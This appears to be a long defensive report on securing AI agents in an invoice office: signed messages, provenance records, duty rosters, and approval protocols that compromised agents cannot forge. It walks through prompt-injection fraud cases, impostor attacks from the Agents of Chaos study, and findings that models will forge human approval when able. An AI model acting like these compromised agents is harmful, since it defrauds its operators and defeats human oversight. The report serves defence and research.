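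Suppose a criminal sends the office a letter in the name of a genuine supplier, giving a new bank account. Text in the letter leads subagent 14 to report that the supplier has confirmed the change and needs £18,400 today. The runtime signs the report. All five checks succeed, since the key is current, the number is new and the document is one of the subagent's own. The message is authentic because subagent 14 wrote it, but what it says is false.

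A signature excludes outsiders and copied messages, but a deceived sender's signature is still valid, so a stronger one wouldn't help. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". Investigators face the same problem when they later read audit logs. Enterprise Security Tech, a trade publication, summarises a report in which compromised agents with excessive permissions approve payments or change contracts while appearing legitimate in such logs.

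Signing still makes the attacker's work harder. With one shared account, anyone who had the password or had misled any of the 21 agents could write as any of them about anything. If each agent signs its own messages, the attacker has to mislead an agent through something it reads, and a misled subagent 14 can write only as itself, about its own hundred documents. The office can also revoke subagent 14's credentials without stopping the other nineteen subagents.

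A green tick beside the word "verified" on the controller's screen could reassure people too much, as HAT-Lab's warnings sometimes did, although nobody appears to have tested this. The label "Sent by subagent 14" is safer because it describes only what the gateway has checked.

### A record of what the subagent had read

A message's provenance is a record of the outside documents the subagent had read before writing it, which shows what could have misled the subagent. The runtime can keep this record because every document passes through it on the way to the model. The model shouldn't keep it, since injected instructions could make the model omit the document that contained them.

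For each document, the runtime records an identifier, a hash of the contents, the time, and the source, such as the accounts mailbox or the office's supplier database. The record should also include text from connected tools, such as a service that validates bank details.

The record must also follow text from one agent to another. A subagent that reads a colleague's summary of a letter hasn't opened the letter, but an instruction in the letter may have survived in the summary. If $D(a,t)$ is the set of outside documents that agent $a$ has read directly by time $t$, and $M(a,t)$ is the set of messages, summaries and stored notes it has read from other agents, its full record is

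$$P(a,t) = D(a,t)\ \cup \bigcup_{m \in M(a,t)} P(m)$$

where $P(m)$ is the record that the writer of $m$ had when writing it. This works only if the runtime attaches a record to everything that agents write for each other, including notes in long-term memory.

The office's orchestrator receives results from all twenty subagents, so under the formula its record lists up to 2,000 documents by evening and is almost useless for tracing any particular message. Any subagent it then instructs inherits the whole list. The office can avoid this by having an ordinary program fill in each subagent's instructions from a fixed template, using only document numbers.

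A subagent that works through its whole batch finishes with at least a hundred documents in its record. Starting a new subagent for each document would cut this to one or two, and a computer can easily issue the 2,000 keys a day this would require. But each subagent would then have even less context for judging what it read. An ordinary program that compares account numbers across all the documents could make up for some of the missing context without any agent reading them together.

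The record shows what a subagent read but not what influenced it. If the record lists a hundred documents, any of them could contain the text that misled the subagent, or they could all be harmless and the model could have made a mistake on its own.

### What the record changes in the invoice office

Without provenance, the controller sees only a signed message in which subagent 14 reports that the supplier has confirmed its new account. A provenance record lets the gateway search the documents the subagent had read for the new account number and add a note to the message: "This account number appears only in a letter that reached the accounts mailbox at 09:12 today, from an address we have not seen before." The controller can then see that the subagent's only basis for the confirmation is the letter that needed confirming, and that someone needs to call the supplier.

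Records of what subagents have read also help a controller check alarms. If a subagent reports that criminals have taken over a supplier's account, and its record contains only one invoice from that supplier, the controller can look at the invoice before freezing any payments. When four subagents raise the same alarm, their records may show that they all read the same document, so the alarms have only one source.

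The gateway has to select from the record because a busy controller has no time to read a hundred document names. A program can pick out the documents that mention the account, supplier or invoice in question and keep the full list one click away. This selection will sometimes miss the document that matters, because an instruction hidden in one supplier's invoice can concern a different supplier.

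A label reading "this agent has read outside material" would be nearly useless, because nearly every useful subagent in the office has to read suppliers' documents to do its job. Suppose injected content caused two of a day's 200 messages, and 196 of the 200 came from subagents that had read something from outside. The label would narrow the controller's search only from 200 messages to 196. Holding every labelled message for checking would stop the office's work, and a controller who saw the label all day would soon ignore it.

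The rule of phoning before paying a new account is more useful here. The gateway can use the record to extend the rule to any request that depends on an account found only in outside documents. If ten of the 200 messages met that condition, and both frauds were among them, the calls would take half of the controller's hour, but the controller could catch both frauds.

### Sending through the orchestrator, directly, or with a copy to a log

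Signatures and records also affect which route a message should take. The main options differ in who could interfere with it:

| Route | Who could forge a message | Who could alter it | Who could drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the orchestrator, which reports in its own words | The orchestrator | The orchestrator | The subagent's runtime or the orchestrator, without trace |
| Directly to the gateway, signed | Anyone who controls the signing component, the issuer or the gateway | The gateway | The subagent's runtime or the gateway, without trace |
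| Directly to the gateway, with a signed copy to a log | The same as for a direct message, but a forgery by the gateway has no matching log entry | The gateway, but the log keeps the original | The gateway, but the log shows that the message is missing; the runtime, if it sends neither copy |

The orchestrator could forward the subagent's signed message unchanged. The signature would make any forgery or alteration detectable, but the orchestrator could still drop the message or hold it until it expired.

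The third route is best for escalations. The runtime must send the log copy itself, because if the gateway made that copy, one fault would lose both. Agents should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. Every few minutes, a small program outside the agents' reach can compare the log with the list of messages the gateway has delivered and report any difference. Without that comparison, the log would help only after someone had noticed a lost message some other way.

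The orchestrator can also receive a copy and attach a comment, which preserves some of its ability to compare results across subagents, but it shouldn't be able to delay the original. None of these routes helps if injected content persuades a subagent that nothing is wrong, because the subagent then never writes a warning.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

The office could build most of the sender checks from existing parts, but standards written specifically for agents are mostly drafts:

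| Standard or project | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Gives a program limited access on someone's behalf | Published and in wide use |
| DPoP, an addition to OAuth | Makes a stolen token useless without the matching key | Published |
| SPIFFE | Gives each running program an identity and short-lived keys | In wide use, maintained outside the IETF |
| WIMSE | IETF work that extends the same approach across systems | Drafts |
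| Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) | Combines these standards for agents | Draft, adopted by the WIMSE working group |
| Workload Authorization Grant | Applies AIMS to platforms that host many agents | One author's draft |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of programs | In development |
| NIST's agent identity project | Practical guidance with worked examples | Planned |

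By September 2026, the IETF's WIMSE working group (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and continued it under a new name. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the document, which may still change considerably. According to API Evangelist, a site that follows software interfaces, none of the group's work had yet become a finished standard.

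NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage than its work on credentials in general. On 15 September 2026 it finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026), which cover issuing, verifying and revoking them, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). For agents, it published a draft concept paper in February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference session in November. That announcement still described the resulting project as a planned one. In October NIST added a post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

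The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard built on OAuth, has mainly described the problem so far. It published a white paper on agent identity in October 2025 and, in its March 2026 response to NIST, called the identity infrastructure that agents rely on "still maturing" (OpenID Foundation, 2026). The group behind both documents leaves writing protocol standards to the foundation's other working groups.

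Standards for provenance are less developed than standards for identity. Booth and colleagues list tracking the sources of prompts and input data as a possible focus for NIST's project, so that a system can consider those sources when deciding what an agent may do. They also ask the public how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions. For now, an office that wants provenance records has to design its own format, and may have to replace it if a standard appears.

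## Establishing that the right person received the message and answered it

Suppose subagent 14 reads a letter that looks forged and writes a warning. The warning's signature is valid, and the gateway has attached the record of what the subagent read. The warning can still reach a controller who went off duty an hour ago, or nobody. If an answer comes back, the gateway must verify that the duty controller gave it, because anyone who can answer in the controller's name can release payments.

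### Addressing messages from a duty roster

Suppliers' documents are full of contact details, and an attacker can add more. If a forged letter gives an address for questions about the account, and the subagent sends its warning there, the attacker learns that someone has noticed the fraud and can reply that everything is in order. A subagent should therefore name a role, such as "duty controller", and never choose an address. The gateway should look up who currently holds that role.

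The gateway looks up the name in a duty roster, which the office manager keeps where the agents can't access it. For each shift, the roster lists the controller, a deputy and the device on which each receives messages. Anyone who can edit the roster can redirect every alarm in the office, so the gateway should accept a change only after two people have confirmed it, and should notify the person who is losing the shift. The agents don't need to read the roster, and a compromised agent that could read it could tell an outsider when the least experienced deputy was on duty.

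The gateway also needs to know that the message arrived. The controller's device can return a signed receipt,

$$r = \text{Sign}_d\big(H(\text{message}),\ \text{state},\ \text{time}\big)$$

where $d$ is the device's secret key and the state is "delivered", "opened" or "accepted". The hash ties the receipt to one message, so an attacker can't present yesterday's receipt for today's alarm. "Accepted" means that the controller has taken the matter on, not that they agree with it. Only that state should stop the clock, since a phone can receive a message while its owner is in a meeting.

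A receipt can't guarantee delivery. In their formal analysis of human approval, Breckenridge and colleagues let the attacker drop or delay messages on every channel, even those the attacker can't read or forge. An office should assume the same. But a missing receipt reveals a loss. The gateway can't tell whether the message or the receipt was lost, so it sends the alarm to the deputy in either case. If only the receipt was lost, this takes a few minutes of the deputy's time.

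The time limit for answering should depend on how soon the harm would happen. If the office's payments leave at 16:00, an alarm at 15:30 can't wait an hour for the controller to come back from lunch. Ten minutes might suit an alarm about a payment due that day. If neither the controller nor the deputy accepts the alarm in time, it goes to the finance director. Approval requests can usually wait longer, since a late payment costs less than a payment to a thief. If nobody answers, the request expires and the payment stays blocked, because silence must never count as approval.

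Having a deputy gives an attacker a choice of approvers. Someone who floods the controller with messages may be trying to get one request passed to a less experienced deputy. The deputy should therefore follow the same rules as the controller and use the same kind of device, and the deputy's screen should show that the controller didn't respond. If both answer and disagree, the refusal should stand until they have talked.

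### Impostors in a live test

Incoming answers are harder to check, because an attacker may only have to sound like the controller. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes what happened when people tried to impersonate the controllers of working agents. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used six agents, often trying to break them. Four of the agents ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to memory, tools and messaging services.

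Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. It could run any command on its machine and rewrite its own operating instructions. Each agent also had an owner, the person who set it up and kept administrative control. Everyone else counted as a non-owner. The agents took their owners' instructions mainly through Discord, and also used it to ask their owners about suspicious emails.

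In one case, an agent turned away someone posing as its owner in one channel and accepted the impostor in another. On many chat services, users can change their display names whenever they like. Discord also gives each account a fixed number, which a program can check against a list of known accounts whenever a message arrives, in any channel. A model that has to notice that the name and number don't match may do so in one conversation and miss it in the next. The number is better evidence than the name, but it identifies the account rather than the person typing.

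In another case, someone impersonating the owner got an agent to send a false emergency message to its contacts. One forged instruction produced many false alarms, all from an agent that the recipients had some reason to trust. A fixed roster would have limited the damage. A subagent in the invoice office can write only to the gateway, so the same trick would have sent one false alarm to one controller, who would still have to decide how to respond.

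The most instructive case looks at first like a success. Two agents rejected an impostor whose story was that someone had stolen the owner's account. To check the story, however, the agents asked the account that was supposed to be stolen. Suppose the reply is "all is well". By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{stolen}\mid\text{reply})}{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{reply})}=\frac{P(\text{reply}\mid\text{stolen})}{P(\text{reply}\mid\text{safe})}\times\frac{P(\text{stolen})}{P(\text{safe})}$$

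An owner whose account is safe will almost certainly send that reply, and so will a thief. The first fraction on the right is therefore close to 1, and the reply should not make the agents any more confident. They reached the right answer because the person really was an impostor. If the person's story had been true, the same check would have led them to obey the thief and ignore the owner.

An agent that accepts another proof of identity, such as an email from a new address or a detail that only the owner should know, gives impostors something to imitate, but an agent that refuses every alternative locks out a real owner who has lost an account, when that owner most needs to stop it. A more capable model wouldn't solve this problem, because the owner and an impostor may send identical messages, and the evidence that would distinguish them lies outside the chat.

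Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures, so their cases don't show how often agents accept impostors, but they point out that one concrete counterexample is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. They also gave the agents more freedom than a careful firm would, though an agent restricted to a single chat window could make the circular check just as easily.

### Calling back on a known number

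Finance departments faced this problem long before they had agents, because criminals also write to clerks in the managing director's name. They use a call-back rule, under which the clerk phones the supposed sender on the number on file. The invoice office already applies this rule before it pays a new account.

The rule works because the clerk chooses how to contact the director. The criminal chose to use email and supplied the reply address and perhaps a phone number. Imitating the director's voice would gain the criminal little, since they would also have to answer the director's phone. Hearing the director's voice on an incoming call is much weaker evidence of identity than hearing it on a call the clerk made.

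A criminal can get around the rule by sending the office a new telephone number for the supplier and then, a month later, new bank details. The office should therefore confirm any change of number by calling the old one. A criminal may also get a telephone company to transfer a number to another phone. That matters less for the controller, whom colleagues can usually meet in person. A person should make the call, because a compromised agent could report a conversation that never happened.

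The gateway can apply the same principle to everyday answers without a phone call. It sends each question to the device listed in the roster and accepts an answer only from that device. If someone writes in the team chat under the controller's name that a payment can go ahead, an agent that reads the message can only ask the gateway to send the question to the controller's device. This takes a real controller a few extra seconds and prevents an impostor from approving the payment.

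### Agreeing in advance how to recover a lost account

The registered device can itself go missing, so the office needs a recovery procedure before anyone has to use it. Under pressure, a colleague would have to choose between a stranger's story and an account that may be in a thief's hands, just as the two agents did. The procedure could run as follows:

1. Anyone on the roster can report a lost phone or account to the office manager, without proof.
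2. The manager suspends the controller's device at once. The deputy takes over, and the gateway cancels any approval that has not yet taken effect.
3. The manager meets the controller, or calls them on a private number that the firm has held since they joined. A colleague who knows the controller confirms their identity separately. Neither of them uses the lost account or asks an agent.
4. The controller registers a new device in the manager's presence, and the gateway permanently revokes the old one.
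5. For the first day, the new device can accept alarms and refuse payments but can't approve payments to new accounts. The gateway announces the change on every other device in the roster.
6. The manager reviews everything the old device approved after the controller last had it.

Suspending a device is easy and restoring one is hard because a false report of loss only puts the deputy in charge for a morning, while a false recovery gives a thief control of the office's payments.

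Easy suspension still gives an attacker a way to remove a careful controller. Authority therefore passes to a named person, the alarms keep running, and the manager should investigate a second unexplained report. Someone who runs agents alone has no manager or deputy, but can register a spare device at the start and lock it away. If both devices are lost, the agents should stay stopped until the person has registered again from the beginning.

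### Why approval needs something the agent can't control

The roster and the recovery procedure both assume that an answer from the controller's device comes from the controller. Breckenridge and colleagues found in tests that many models will supply a person's approval themselves if they have access to the means of giving it. They also worked out what a device must do to justify the assumption. They call the goal inalienable human-in-the-loop, meaning human approval that an agent can't take over.

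Their analysis, published in October 2026, has three parties: the human, who decides; the service, which carries out approved actions; and the platform, the computer between them through which the human works. In the invoice office, these are the controller, the gateway and the shared server. The researchers assume that the agent controls the platform completely. This is a strong assumption, but agents have escaped from restricted environments before, and a design that withstands complete control also withstands partial control.

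An approval protocol has to meet two requirements. Completeness means that the service accepts an approval that an honest human gave. Approval-binding means that the service never accepts an approval for a message that the human didn't see and approve. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since a gateway could satisfy completeness by releasing every payment or approval-binding by refusing every payment.

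The researchers prove that no protocol can meet both requirements if every message between the human and the service passes through the platform. The agent sees everything the human receives, because it all comes through the platform. In the model, the human begins with no secrets and follows known rules for answering, so the agent can work out exactly what the human would send to say yes, and send it while the human is saying no. The service receives the same messages whether the yes is real or forged, so it must accept both or refuse both.

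A password does not solve this problem, even if the controller keeps it outside the server, because the controller has to type it into the server to use it. The agent can then display a harmless payment, collect the password and submit it with a different payment. A longer password or a second one would fail in the same way.

The proof therefore requires a trusted entity, which is honest, can keep secrets and lies outside the agent's control. This could be a bank branch that the controller visits in person, but usually it is a device. The researchers prove that such a device is not enough by itself. What matters is how it communicates with the human and with the service. They call a channel authentic if the agent can't alter or insert messages on it, and confidential if the agent can't read it. A protocol that meets both requirements exists if and only if

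$$\big(D\!\to\!H\ \text{confidential}\ \ \text{or}\ \ H\!\to\!D\ \text{authentic}\big)\ \ \text{and}\ \ \big(S\!\to\!D\ \text{confidential}\ \ \text{or}\ \ D\!\to\!S\ \text{authentic}\big)$$

where $D$ is the device, $H$ the human and $S$ the service.

The condition on the left is that either the device can show the controller something the agent can't read, or the controller can tell the device something the agent can't forge. For example, a device with a private screen can display the payment together with a fresh code. The controller types both into the server, which passes them back to the device, and the device signs the payment only if the code belongs to that payment. The agent then sees the code but can't use it for another payment.

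The condition on the right concerns the device and the gateway. If it fails, the agent can run an imitation of the device and register the imitation's key instead of the real one. The gateway will then check every signature correctly but accept approvals from the agent. Meanwhile, the controller may have an excellent device that has never communicated with the gateway.

### Which devices qualify

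A gateway can't inspect someone's phone directly, so it has to rely on evidence. Some devices provide an attestation, which is a statement the gateway can trace to the manufacturer. It shows that the device itself created a particular key, and it can also show whether the owner can copy that key off the device.

If a controller can extract the key, they can avoid the work of approval by giving it to an agent that approves everything, and later blame the agent for a bad payment. Breckenridge and colleagues call a protocol strong if it holds even against a human who tries to delegate this way, and weak if it holds only when the human is honest. The difference matters a lot when the human is accountable, because only a strong protocol leaves evidence that a person, not an agent, approved the action.

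Judged by these conditions, several common security products fail:

| Device | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code by text message or email | Fails | The agent may be able to read the code, and anyone can imitate the sender |
| Authenticator app that generates codes | Fails | The service can't verify where the secret is, and the controller types the code into the agent's machine |
| App that asks the user to tap "approve" | Fails | The service can't verify that a genuine app holds the key |
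| Security key that the user touches to sign in | Fails | It has no screen, so a touch doesn't show what the person agreed to |
| Hardware wallet using a key derived from the owner's recovery phrase | Weak | The owner can copy the key |
| Hardware wallet using a key that nobody can copy | Strong | It has its own screen and buttons, and an attested key |
| Countersign, the researchers' phone app | Strong | It meets both conditions if the phone's operating system is sound |

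A security key is one of the best defences against phishing, and it protects a sign-in, where only the person's identity has to be verified. When the controller approves a payment, the gateway must also verify which payment they approved. The key doesn't prove this, because a compromised server can display one payment and send the key another.

Apps that ask for a tap have further weaknesses. The tap usually approves an identifier the service picked, not the text on the screen. Software can imitate a touch, and many of these apps fall back on text messages when something goes wrong. Hardware wallets, which are made to protect cryptocurrency, would need a purpose-built app before an office could use them for this.

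### How Countersign meets the conditions

Countersign is a prototype that uses an ordinary Android phone or iPhone as the trusted device. To approve a payment, the controller reads it on the phone and presents a fingerprint or face. The sensor sends its reading to secure hardware inside the phone, so other software can't fake the reading. But a fingerprint or face shows only that the controller approved something, so the app must also make sure that the controller sees the payment the app is about to sign. On Android, the app prevents other apps from drawing over the request and checks that nothing covers its window. iOS doesn't let one app draw over another.

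These measures make the channel from the controller to the phone authentic, but they don't make the screen private, since accessibility software can read what other apps display. Countersign doesn't need a private screen, because the condition requires either authenticity or privacy, not both.

The phone creates a signing key in its secure hardware, from which nobody can export it. The gateway uses evidence traceable to Google or Apple to confirm that a genuine copy of the app holds the key, and then accepts only approvals signed with that key. The central logic takes about 800 lines of code on the server and about 150 in each phone app, but an office would still have to change its gateway to use it.

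The main weakness is that the gateway has to trust the phone's operating system to display the right text. Android once had a feature, Protected Confirmation, in which secure hardware displayed the message and signed exactly what it had shown. Google withdrew it because few developers used it and it was expensive to maintain.

On an iPhone, the gateway also can't tell whether someone has removed Apple's built-in protections, and it relies on the app, not the hardware, to confirm that each signature needs a fingerprint or face. The evidence can also be out of date. An Android phone supplies a new report with each approval, but the report can miss an attack on the core of the operating system since the phone last started. An office that used Android phones could shorten that period by having controllers restart them every morning. On an iPhone, the evidence can miss any such attack since registration.

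The proofs also depend on the gateway having registered each device to its real owner. If the controller registered a phone through a server that an agent already controlled, an accomplice could enter a genuine phone under the controller's name. Registering in person, as in the recovery procedure, prevents this. Breckenridge and colleagues leave recovery unsolved, but they note that replacing a lost key means going through something like registration again. If an office restores lost access by text message, its protection is no stronger than that of the text message, however carefully it protects registration.

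Consumer products have begun to require a similar step before purchases. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), a Filipino-language edition of its release notes, introduces a wallet for the company's personal agent in November. The user reviews the seller, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The agent never sees the card number. This is clearly better than a passcode sent to a mailbox, but a fingerprint prompt alone doesn't establish either condition. Both also depend on what the service can verify about the phone.

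A trusted device can't make the controller read the screen, and its guarantee is only as useful as the description of the payment on it. The device also doesn't help when an attacker blocks an alarm before it arrives, so the office still needs receipts and deputies.

### Approvals passed on by another agent

Agents also pass approvals on to each other. The orchestrator might write to subagent 14 that the controller has agreed to a payment, or a subagent might report the same to the orchestrator. Either agent could be repeating a sentence from a supplier's letter.

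AI companies train their models to weigh such messages by their source. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, gives an orchestrator the role of an operator or user towards its subagents, so a subagent should give weight to its instructions. The orchestrator should treat whatever a subagent sends back as information to consider, and needn't follow any instructions it contains. If a subagent reports that the controller has approved a payment, the orchestrator should therefore check that claim before treating the payment as approved.

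A subagent gets less protection from this arrangement, because a compromised orchestrator still has the authority to instruct it. Another of the constitution's rules helps somewhat. When a user's message includes unverified text that claims to come from someone with more authority, Claude should be wary of giving that text more than a user's trust. By the same reasoning, a subagent should trust "the controller has approved this" no more than it trusts the orchestrator that wrote it. Askell and colleagues relax the rule for messages that ask for more caution, so a subagent could act on an unverified "stop" but not on an unverified "go ahead", which matches the difference between suspending a device and restoring one.

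*Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the constitution doesn't really cover communication between agents. That is a little harsh, since it has a short passage on orchestrators, but the passage doesn't specifically address approvals. Askell and colleagues expect to publish more detailed guidance on multi-agent settings.

OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* ranks instructions by their source, with the company's own rules first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. Tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it, so an approval relayed as tool output is by default only information. OpenAI's March 2026 post *Our approach to the Model Spec* keeps the principle that instructions with higher authority prevail.

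However, the ranking depends on labels that the application attaches to each message, and the model can't check them. OpenAI describes the "user" label as covering what people type and any other data a developer wants to supply. If the invoice office's software passed subagents' reports to the orchestrator under that label, the orchestrator could give a sentence from a supplier's letter the same authority as a user's message. The developer should pass such reports as tool output or mark them as untrusted text.

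Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents intend, so the office shouldn't leave the decision to a model. If the gateway releases a payment only on a signature from the controller's registered device, a false report of approval can't move any money, even if an agent believes it. When an agent needs to know that the controller has agreed before it can continue, the gateway can send the signed approval to the agent's runtime, which checks the signature before the model sees anything.

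A controller may reasonably want the orchestrator to approve small payments without asking. They can use the registered device to set a limit in the gateway, for example £50 per payment to suppliers the office already pays, expiring on Friday. If the orchestrator later sent a message that the controller had raised the limit to £5,000, the gateway would keep the old limit until the controller confirmed the change on the same device.

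## Preparing an approval request that can be checked

A signature from the controller's registered phone shows that the controller agreed to something, but it protects the office only if the gateway then makes the payment the controller read about. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes a two-part test: a compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action the system carries out.

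The registered device deals with the first condition. The second requires effect binding, which makes an approval valid for only one exact action, so that an agent cannot have the controller approve an honest payment and then change the account number. It also requires trusted rendering, in which the gateway builds the text that the approver reads from the action itself rather than from the agent's account of it. This prevents the agent from describing a payment falsely and obtaining a valid approval for the real one.

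### The European rule for payments

Payment regulators adopted a similar rule before agents existed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires banks and other payment firms to tell customers the amount and the payee when they authorise an online payment. The code that authorises the payment must be specific to both, and a change to either must make it invalid. The firm may accept each code only once and must protect the displayed details from tampering.

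The regulation also contains a version of the first condition. A customer has to prove their identity in at least two ways, for example with a password and a phone, and a breach of one must not make the other unreliable. If the customer uses both on a single general-purpose device, the firm must guard against the risk that someone has compromised the device.

For a batch of payments, the rule requires the code to be specific only to the total and the payees. A compromised agent could therefore move money from one payee to another without changing the total. An office that approves supplier payments in batches should bind the code to every amount and every account.

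The EU is replacing the law behind this regulation. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted the successor laws on 29 October 2026. A payment firm should check the new texts before relying on the details above.

### Who writes the question

Suppose injected content leads subagent 14 to request an £18,400 payment to a thief's account and describe it as a routine payment to the supplier's usual account. Whether the payment goes through depends on who writes the text the controller reads and where the controller answers.

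The simplest design, in which the agent asks in the team chat and waits for a "yes", meets neither condition. The agent writes the question, and any agent with access to the shared chat account can answer it. The "yes" also doesn't specify a payment, so an agent could apply it to a different one.

Sending the approval card to the controller's phone prevents the agent from answering it. But if the agent writes the card, it can describe a payment to a thief as a routine payment to the usual account, and the controller may approve it. Tying the approval to the payment stored in the gateway doesn't prevent this, because the stored payment is the one to the thief and the controller was never shown where the money would go.

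If the gateway builds the card from the stored payment, the controller sees the account number that will receive the money. The gateway can also add that the office has never paid this account. The agent can still write a false explanation, but it no longer determines the payment details the controller sees.

### From a proposed payment to a signed approval

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway of this last kind, called Agent Step-Up, as a reference in their experiments. It uses two standard tools, a digest and a passkey.

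A digest is a hash, the short fingerprint used in the subagents' signatures. Agent Step-Up computes it from a standard form of the action, because otherwise two programs could write the same payment with its fields in a different order and get different digests. The standard form lists the tool, the kind of effect (such as "pay" or "send"), every detail of the action, everyone it would reach, the user and agent involved, and an expiry time. The gateway rejects any request with a field it doesn't recognise. It also allows at most one amount per action, so an agent can't make a large payment look small by adding a second figure that seems to cancel it.

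The standard form should contain final values. If an approval covered a payment to "the supplier's usual account", someone could change the account on file after the controller approved the payment, and the digest would still match. The gateway should look up the account number first and put it in the form.

A passkey is a secret key that stays with the user's device or account and signs only for the website that registered it. The website keeps the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. Agent Step-Up requires the user to unlock the passkey for each approval, for example with a fingerprint. The passkey signs a challenge, a value that the gateway computes afresh for every request:

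$$h = H(\text{action in standard form}), \qquad c = H(\text{purpose},\ h,\ \text{id},\ n,\ g)$$

Here $h$ is the digest and $c$ is the challenge. The purpose is a fixed label marking this as an approval, $\text{id}$ identifies the request, and $n$ is a number the gateway never uses twice. If the controller also allows similar actions in future, $g$ is the digest of that permission; otherwise $g$ is empty. Because $h$ is part of $c$, signing the challenge also signs the exact action.

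For the £18,400 payment, the process would run as follows:

1. Subagent 14 sends the payment to the gateway, with an explanation if it wants to give one.
2. The gateway puts the payment in standard form, computes the digest, and applies the office's policy, which can allow the payment, refuse it or require approval.
3. If the payment needs approval, the gateway stores it and gives the subagent only a reference number. The subagent receives neither the card nor the challenge.
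4. The controller opens the gateway's page on their phone and reads a card built from the stored payment.
5. If the controller approves, the passkey signs the challenge, and the gateway checks the signature against the public key it holds.
6. The subagent returns with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and makes the stored payment.

If the subagent resends the payment details in the last step and they differ from the stored ones, the gateway refuses to pay. Two simultaneous attempts to use the same approval can't both succeed, because the gateway marks the approval as used in a single indivisible operation. The gateway adds little delay. On a laptop, it took about 3.5 milliseconds to handle a request and about as long to check a signature, not counting network delay or the person's response time.

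The researchers also modelled the design in Tamarin, a program that can find attacks on a security protocol or prove that none exists within the model. Tamarin proved that an action goes ahead only if the user has approved that action, under three assumptions. The first is that the user decides from the gateway's fields and ignores the agent's explanation. The second is that nobody else registers the user's first passkey. The third is that the page on the phone displays the action whose challenge it passes to the passkey, which is necessary because the passkey signs the challenge without displaying it. When the researchers removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

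### Building the card

One of the paper's examples shows how much it matters whether the agent or the gateway writes the approval text. A user asks a compromised agent to email a report to their boss. The agent adds a blind copy to an outside address, but its description mentions only the boss. Everything in the description is true, so an approver who reads it has no reason to object. The gateway's card lists both recipients in its title and shows that there are two.

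The researchers gave both versions to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the request when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the card.

Agent Step-Up follows several rules to keep an agent from using the contents of an action to mislead the approver. The gateway makes invisible characters visible and shortens long values, with a notice that there is more text. It keeps field names chosen by the agent in a separate part of the card, so they can't pass for the gateway's own labels. It displays values so that two different actions never produce the same card. The card's title lists everyone the action would reach, because a hurried approver may read only that.

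A supplier can choose a trading name that resembles another firm's, so the invoice office's card should show the account number and the name in the office's own records. Kodathala and colleagues found a related weakness in sample code for the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's standard for purchases by agents. The protocol tied each approval to the merchant's identifier, but the sample card displayed a name the merchant had chosen, so two payees could look the same.

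### What trusted rendering and binding achieved

A test of trusted rendering replayed 609 pairs of a user's task and an injected task from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. In each, the agent requested the injected action but described the one the user wanted. A simulated approver compared what it saw with the user's task. The attack succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw the agent's description and 3% of the time when it saw the gateway's card. All the attacks in that 3% used actions, such as fetching a web page, that the policy allowed without approval.

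The simulated approver was a program that compared every field of the card with the correct values. The researchers treat its performance as an upper limit on what a person could do. A second simulated approver accepted the agent's explanation whenever one was shown. With this approver, the card made no difference, and the attack still succeeded 54% of the time. Removing the explanation reduced that to 5%.

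Binding protected against agents that changed or reused an approval after the human had given it. In the scripted tests, every such attempt succeeded when an approval covered a whole session instead of one action, while none succeeded under Agent Step-Up. Unlike the benefit of trusted rendering, this protection doesn't depend on the approver's attention, because the gateway compares the digests.

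A card showing only the amount and payee, as the European rule requires, gave weaker protection for actions other than payments. When the agent described its actions honestly and the simulated approver sometimes overlooked a detail, 20% of injected actions went through with the short card and 6% with the full one. The short card left out an email's subject, its text and any extra recipient. An office that also lets agents send email or change supplier records needs different fields for each kind of action.

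Permission for similar future actions had mixed effects. In one scenario, the agent tried to use such a permission to send an email to a new recipient. Offering the permission cut the attack's success from 20% to zero when the simulated approver read the main fields but sometimes missed a change. It raised success from 30% to 70% when the simulated approver approved 30% of requests without reading them, because one careless approval also covered later uses. The controller's standing limit of £50 for known suppliers is a permission of this kind, so setting it deserves more care than approving any single payment under it.

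### Language models as approvers

Some companies already let a language model approve an agent's actions, so the researchers also tested 15 current models from nine vendors. Each judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks, such as one for a large amount that the user had asked for. The models caught 30% of the attacks from the agent's description alone and 98% from the gateway's card. Every model improved with the card, and the weakest caught 90%.

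The models refused none of the harmless requests when they read the agent's description, but they refused 16% when they read the card. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test material. To avoid real content, the researchers used placeholder text in the messages, and it appeared on the card but not in the description. The models gave the placeholder as the reason for 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those, the rate would have been about 2%. The placeholders explain little of the improvement in catching attacks. Even if every refusal of an attack that mentioned a placeholder were counted as a miss, the models would have caught 92% of attacks.

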